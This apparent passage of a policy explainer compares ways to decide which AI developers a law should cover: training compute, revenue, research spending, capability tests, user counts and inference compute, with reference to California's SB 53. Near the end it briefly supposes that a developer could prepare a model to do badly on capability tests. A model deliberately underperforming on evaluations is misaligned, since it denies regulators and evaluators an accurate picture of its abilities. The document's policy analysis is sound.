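The forecast covers only notable models, such as widely used or record-setting ones, and counts all versions built on the same base model as one. A law that counted each version separately would apply to more models.

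The published count is much less certain than it appears from these figures. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might belong on it. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Eight other models have no numerical estimate. Grok 4, which came out shortly afterwards, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and was still the largest training run listed in a later Epoch AI summary. That makes three known models above 10²⁶ FLOP, far fewer than the median forecast of about 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. The forecast may still be right, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

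When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also assumes that compute can be inferred from capability, so its estimates cannot be independent evidence that the two are correlated. A regulator that could demand developers' records would not need to rely on these estimates.

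### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it without the developer's involvement. The time these models take to match the best closed ones therefore indicates how long a new capability stays with a few companies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

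The lag for open-weight models varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Open-weight developers who catch up after a short lag still need much of the original compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a capability every eight months, a developer who catches up after four months needs about 71 per cent of the original amount. Even at Ho's rate of a tenfold reduction each year, the developer needs 46 per cent. If the leading model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower would need at least 2.3 × 10²⁶, which is still well above the American threshold, though distillation might reduce the total further.

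### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari, she considers them shortsighted because they leave out improvements at inference and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and risk. In her view, a model with more compute may even be less risky than one with less. Grok 4 is some evidence for this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

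In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI developers already want to use less compute because it is an expense, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. By contrast, most banks want to grow even though American banking law imposes stricter rules on larger ones. Ball cites a model from the company Cohere that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one eighteenth as many parameters.

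Ball's account of the incentive is convincing, but so far the largest developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build more ambitious models, which is why the compute behind leading models grew fivefold a year even as algorithms improved. The incentive matters more for companies near a threshold, because a small reduction in compute could free them from a legal duty.

Ball also describes a dilemma for legislators. If they keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, only the largest companies will have duties, and smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10²⁶, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball saw little benefit in covering only the largest companies, because he thought they already took safety seriously. People who trust those companies less will see more value in making them publish their precautions.

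The usual reply, which Heim makes, is that a threshold is only a first filter. Epoch AI agrees that the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Ho's work on competition supports this, since he doubts that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up the difference through better algorithms, copying and distillation combined. If the filter also catches a disappointing model such as Grok 4, examining it wastes little effort.

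The reply works only if someone updates the threshold, and whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Officials would have to raise it as budgets grow if they want to keep singling out the largest models, or lower it as algorithms improve if they want to keep finding models with a particular dangerous capability. The table starts both thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, on the assumption that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months.

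| Purpose of the threshold | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest models | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Find a fixed capability | 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, the right threshold for finding the largest models would be 200 times the right threshold for finding dangerous ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, while *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the AI Act gives no formula for doing so. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the American threshold but not lower it, which suits a search for the largest models.

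Updating the threshold would also fail to correct for post-training, distillation and inference, because these change the relationship between compute and capability by different amounts for different models. Officials could revise one number every year if algorithms improved at the same rate for everyone, but no single number can be right for both o1 and Grok 4.

A threshold designed to find the largest systems can also miss specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway because of its capabilities. The lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order would probably have covered ESM3.

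## Other ways to decide which AI developers to regulate

Instead of training compute, a law could use a developer's revenue, its research spending, its models' test results, how many people use them or how much compute they use to answer queries. Revenue and research spending also use money as a proxy for harm, and both can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, could identify that company, but only once the model exists. To address this, a law could use a simple number that is available early to decide which developers must run tests, then use the results to decide which have further duties.

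### Matching the trigger to its purpose

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise California on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommends starting with the purpose of the law. To spare start-ups, legislators can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent people from misusing a particular ability, they can test models for it. If they fear widespread disruption when a model fails, they can count its users.

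The report then covers when a developer can know that it has crossed the threshold, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A developer that learns only after release that the law covers its model cannot go back and handle the training data differently, so timing limits what a law can demand. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise exempt themselves. Under an earlier New York rule on AI, companies judged for themselves whether they had to comply. Most published nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether those companies were exempt or ignoring the rule.

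Three imaginary developers show how the triggers differ. A large company sells a popular assistant. A small company sells 300 businesses a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. A non-profit trains a model and releases its weights for anyone to download. The first four thresholds in the table come from existing laws or published proposals, and the last two are invented.

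| Trigger | Large company | Small company | Non-profit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶: covered | 6 × 10²⁵: missed | 2 × 10²⁵: missed |
| Revenue above $500 million a year | $8 billion: covered | $15 million: missed | None: missed |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | $6 billion: covered | $300 million: missed | $60 million: missed |
| At least 10,000 business users | 200,000: covered | 300: missed | Unknown |
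| Score of 70% or more on a hacking test | 82%: covered | 78%: covered | 61% as released, 74% after others modify it |
| Inference compute above 10²⁶ FLOP a year | 2.2 × 10²⁶: covered | 2 × 10²⁴: missed | Unknown |

Every trigger covers the large company, so the choice of trigger matters mostly for the other two. DeepSeek partly resembles the non-profit group, since it also releases its weights. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold. Yet US government tests had found that these models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

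### Revenue

SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million to satisfy opponents, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Developers below the threshold need to report only basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part, so the revenue test determines whether a developer must tell the public how dangerous it thinks its model is.

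Revenue is easy to measure, and auditors and tax authorities can check it. *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates by common control, so a developer cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary. But a revenue test can be late to identify a large developer. Under SB 53, if a small company trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and earned $600 million in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028.

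*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that revenue is the best way to separate start-ups from large companies. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in exempting companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little.

Appenzeller and Perault's main objection to cost tests is that several companies may share the work of building one model. If one company spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million refining the result, it is unclear whether the refined model cost $10 million or $50 million. An extreme case is a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning produced by R1. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the research by both companies that led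 to it cost closer to $1 billion. At the price and chip speed used earlier, the run would have cost about $2,100, which is still a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

Revenue avoids this accounting problem, and companies with large sales can more easily pay for lawyers and auditors. That is a good reason to give them more paperwork, but their models are not necessarily more dangerous. Appenzeller and Perault criticise compute and cost tests for mistaking "input proxies—math and money—for the actual harms." The same criticism applies to revenue, which is also a monetary proxy for harm.

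The level of the threshold can matter as much as the choice of measure. Appenzeller and Perault object to a Colorado proposal that set the threshold at $5 million, because it would capture many start-ups. They speak more favourably of a Texas proposal that set it at $100 billion. The Texas threshold would exempt even the large company in the table, which has $8 billion in revenue and a model trained with four times as much compute as California's threshold.

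Bommasani and colleagues advise against using generic measures of company size. Some leading AI developers have few employees relative to their influence, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a small AI shopping assistant would have no duties under the law.

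### Annual research spending

Dean Ball criticised compute thresholds in 2024. In 2025, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative, an entity-based trigger, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. This trigger depends on a fact about the company instead of a fact about one of its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some AI risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none crosses a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators largely supervise banks as companies, rather than product by product, because financial products change quickly and one bad decision can make a safe product risky. Drug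 regulators, by contrast, approve drugs one at a time, since a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

The sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a company's duties can begin before it starts a training run. Regulators would also not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. They could require a company to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its models.

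Accounts show how much a company spent, but officials would still have to decide which projects count. The sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model broad, human-like abilities. A drug company's chemistry model would probably fall outside it, but a general research assistant built by the same company might not. Companies might also try to avoid regulation by dividing their research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using tests such as those for common control in banking law. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, because so few companies develop frontier AI.

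The rule would miss both the small company and the non-profit group. To cover the non-profit group, legislators would have to lower the threshold from $1 billion to below $60 million, which could bring in many companies with unremarkable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. In that case they would favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate those developers.

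Revenue and research spending also respond differently to falling costs. If a company spends $1.2 billion a year on research and the same work later costs half as much, its spending falls to $600 million unless it does more research. It then drops below the spending threshold, although its models are just as capable. Its revenue may not change, because revenue depends on what customers pay. A company with 10 million subscribers at $5 a month earns $600 million a year. If competition forces the price down to $4, it earns $480 million and falls below California's revenue threshold with the same number of users.

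So far, though, budgets have been growing. If the small company's research spending grew 3.5-fold in a year, as the cost of training leading models has, it would rise from $300 million to $1.05 billion and cross the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity-based threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. That is plausible for the list of leading companies, but less plausible for a dollar threshold when budgets are growing this quickly.

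Research spending has its clearest advantage over revenue when regulators need to identify a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. Revenue is more useful for judging whether a developer can afford an audit.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation comes closest to measuring what legislators care about. In the table, the hacking test is the only trigger that clearly covers the small company. Outside testers can repeat the evaluation if the developer gives them access to the model, but they usually cannot see the model's training records.

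Deciding what the test should measure is harder. A model that fails a hacking test may still be dangerous in biology, and experts disagree about which tests deserve trust. The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

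A law that covers models with a success rate of at least 70 per cent would cover this model if testers allowed ten attempts, but not if they allowed only one. An attacker who can recognise a success and pay for ten attempts would succeed at the ten-attempt rate.

The non-profit group's model raises a similar difficulty. It scores 61 per cent as released, but anyone can download it and train it further, and modest extra training raises its score to 74 per cent. Regulators would have to test modified versions of open-weight models and decide how much modification to allow for.

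Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability trigger discourages developers from looking for danger. If legal duties apply only after a bad test result, a developer can avoid them by testing carelessly or not at all. This would be especially harmful now, because governments and the public still learn much of what they know about dangerous capabilities from developers. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the test, but it would then need another trigger to decide which developers must run it.

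A test result also comes too late to trigger duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Training compute and planned spending are more useful triggers for these duties.

SB 53 already uses capability thresholds, but large developers choose the tests and set the thresholds themselves. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither the small company nor the non-profit group has to publish one.

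California recently enacted two laws that may make it easier to require outside evaluation. One sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The independent organisations could check a developer's results, but legislators would still have to decide which results trigger a duty.

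### Users and inference compute

Counting users makes most sense if the concern is dependence. When hospitals, banks and government offices all rely on one model, a fault in it can disrupt them all, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact.

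The number of business users can understate or overstate a model's impact. A single business user might put the model into an app with 50 million customers, while 10,000 small firms might use it only to correct their spelling. Bommasani and colleagues point out that how a model is used also matters, such as whether employers rely on it to choose whom to hire.

A model also has no user count until it is released, and the developer of an open-weight model may never have one. The non-profit group can count downloads, but one download might serve a student or an entire company. Regulators would need surveys or reports from the businesses that run the model to estimate the real number of users. The small company can easily count its 300 customers, but that number doesn't measure how dangerous its model is.

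Inference compute looks like a natural replacement for training compute now that models improve when they work on a problem for longer. A law could add up all the operations a developer uses to run its models in a year. Using about two operations per parameter for each token, the total is roughly

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Suppose the large company's model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Each answer then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If 300 million people each ask ten questions a day, the yearly total is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

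The small company's model is the same size, but its customers use it for long investigations of 10 million tokens each. A million of these take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold in the table. A customer who finds a way into a power company's network in one investigation uses 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, too little to notice in a yearly total. An annual inference threshold therefore mainly identifies popular products, much as a user count does.

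A law could instead apply to any model that may use more than a certain amount of compute on one task. This rule would track the danger more closely, but a user could divide a long task into several short ones to stay under the limit. Cloud companies could report heavy use of their chips, but they would not see someone running the non-profit group's model on private hardware.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss inference as a reason to distrust training thresholds, but they don't discuss using it to trigger regulation. The closest option they mention is a company's total spending on compute, which could include the cost of running models as well as training them. Inference is probably more useful for setting test conditions than for deciding which developers to regulate. A regulator could require evaluators to give a model as much computing as a determined customer could buy, as Ord recommends.

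| Trigger | What it measures | When the answer is available | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales | After the year ends | Auditors and tax authorities | Capable developers that sell little |
| Research spending | Investment in AI | In advance, if plans count | Auditors with access to the accounts | Capable models built cheaply |
| Capability evaluation | Performance on chosen tests | Once there is a model to test | Outside testers with access to the model | Abilities that nobody tested |
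| Users | Reach | After release | The developer, except for models that others run | Dangerous models with few users |
| Inference compute | How much people use a model, and for how long | During use | Owners of the computers | A few dangerous tasks, or use on private hardware |

### Combining triggers

A law can impose a duty only on developers that meet several tests, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, or on any developer that meets at least one. Requiring several tests exempts more start-ups, but it also leaves more gaps than any one test would.

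Letting any one of several tests trigger the law does not help much if they all measure size. The small company and the non-profit group fall below the thresholds for compute, revenue and research spending, so a law triggered by any one of them would still miss both.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists a wider range of tests, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. If investors had put $1.2 billion into the small company and valued it at $12 billion, it would meet two of those tests despite its low revenue. Investment is often better evidence of a young laboratory's ambitions than sales are, though a valuation can change with market sentiment. The measure also requires a company to have AI systems with certain capabilities, so it might not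 cover a company that only has a high valuation.

The non-profit group has no investors, so a rule based on money would still miss it. A two-stage law could cover it. For example, the law could require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to pay for standard tests by an outside evaluator, and impose further duties only on those whose models perform above a set level. All three imaginary developers would have to pay for the tests. The large and small companies would then have further duties, and so would the non-profit group if the tests took modification of its model into account.

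This arrangement would follow the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who share Heim's view that training compute works best as a first filter. It would also address much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, because a developer could not avoid the second stage by declining to test. A developer could still prepare a model to do badly on the tests, so the evaluator would need enough access to look for signs of this.

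However, the first stage would include more developers that don't need to be regulated. At least 33 models had already reached 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. The burden is tolerable if a test costs little, but it could be serious for a non-profit with a budget of $60 million if a test takes specialists several months.

Specialised models such as ESM3 would still not be covered unless officials could designate them individually, as they can in the EU. A scientific panel there can also alert the Commission to a model below the numerical thresholds. Individual designation is more flexible than a numerical threshold, but developers cannot predict it as easily, and officials have to learn about the model first.

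### Who updates the definitions

An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature.

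The department has to consider much the same questions that Bommasani and colleagues raised. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training or release and that outsiders can verify. It must also consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and align its recommendations with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes.

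These criteria favour compute and money over capability tests, because a developer cannot know in advance how a future model will perform on a hacking test. The department could still recommend a capability test as a second stage, since the law requires it to aim for early answers only "if possible."

Updates are slower now that the attorney general has lost this power. Suppose the department recommends a new compute threshold on 1 January 2027, the legislature adopts it that September and it takes effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, it would fall by almost two thirds during that year. An attorney general could have acted sooner, but a company might then have faced new duties without a vote by elected legislators. A compromise would let officials change the threshold within statutory limits and leave any new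 kind of trigger to the legislature.

The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the official register of agency reports listed none as filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

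*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer and published in November, gives advice on implementing SB 53. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both would help the department judge whether the definitions are missing dangerous models. If several serious incidents involved models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, legislators would have better evidence for changing the threshold than they had when they adopted it. But SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so reports about these models, which the department needs most, are likely to be the least complete.

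Eight days after that study appeared, California's Government Operations Agency went much further, recommending that the state set baseline safety standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If "all" is taken literally, the standards would need no size threshold and would cover the small company, the non-profit group and a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting someone else's model. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide which companies the standards should actually cover.
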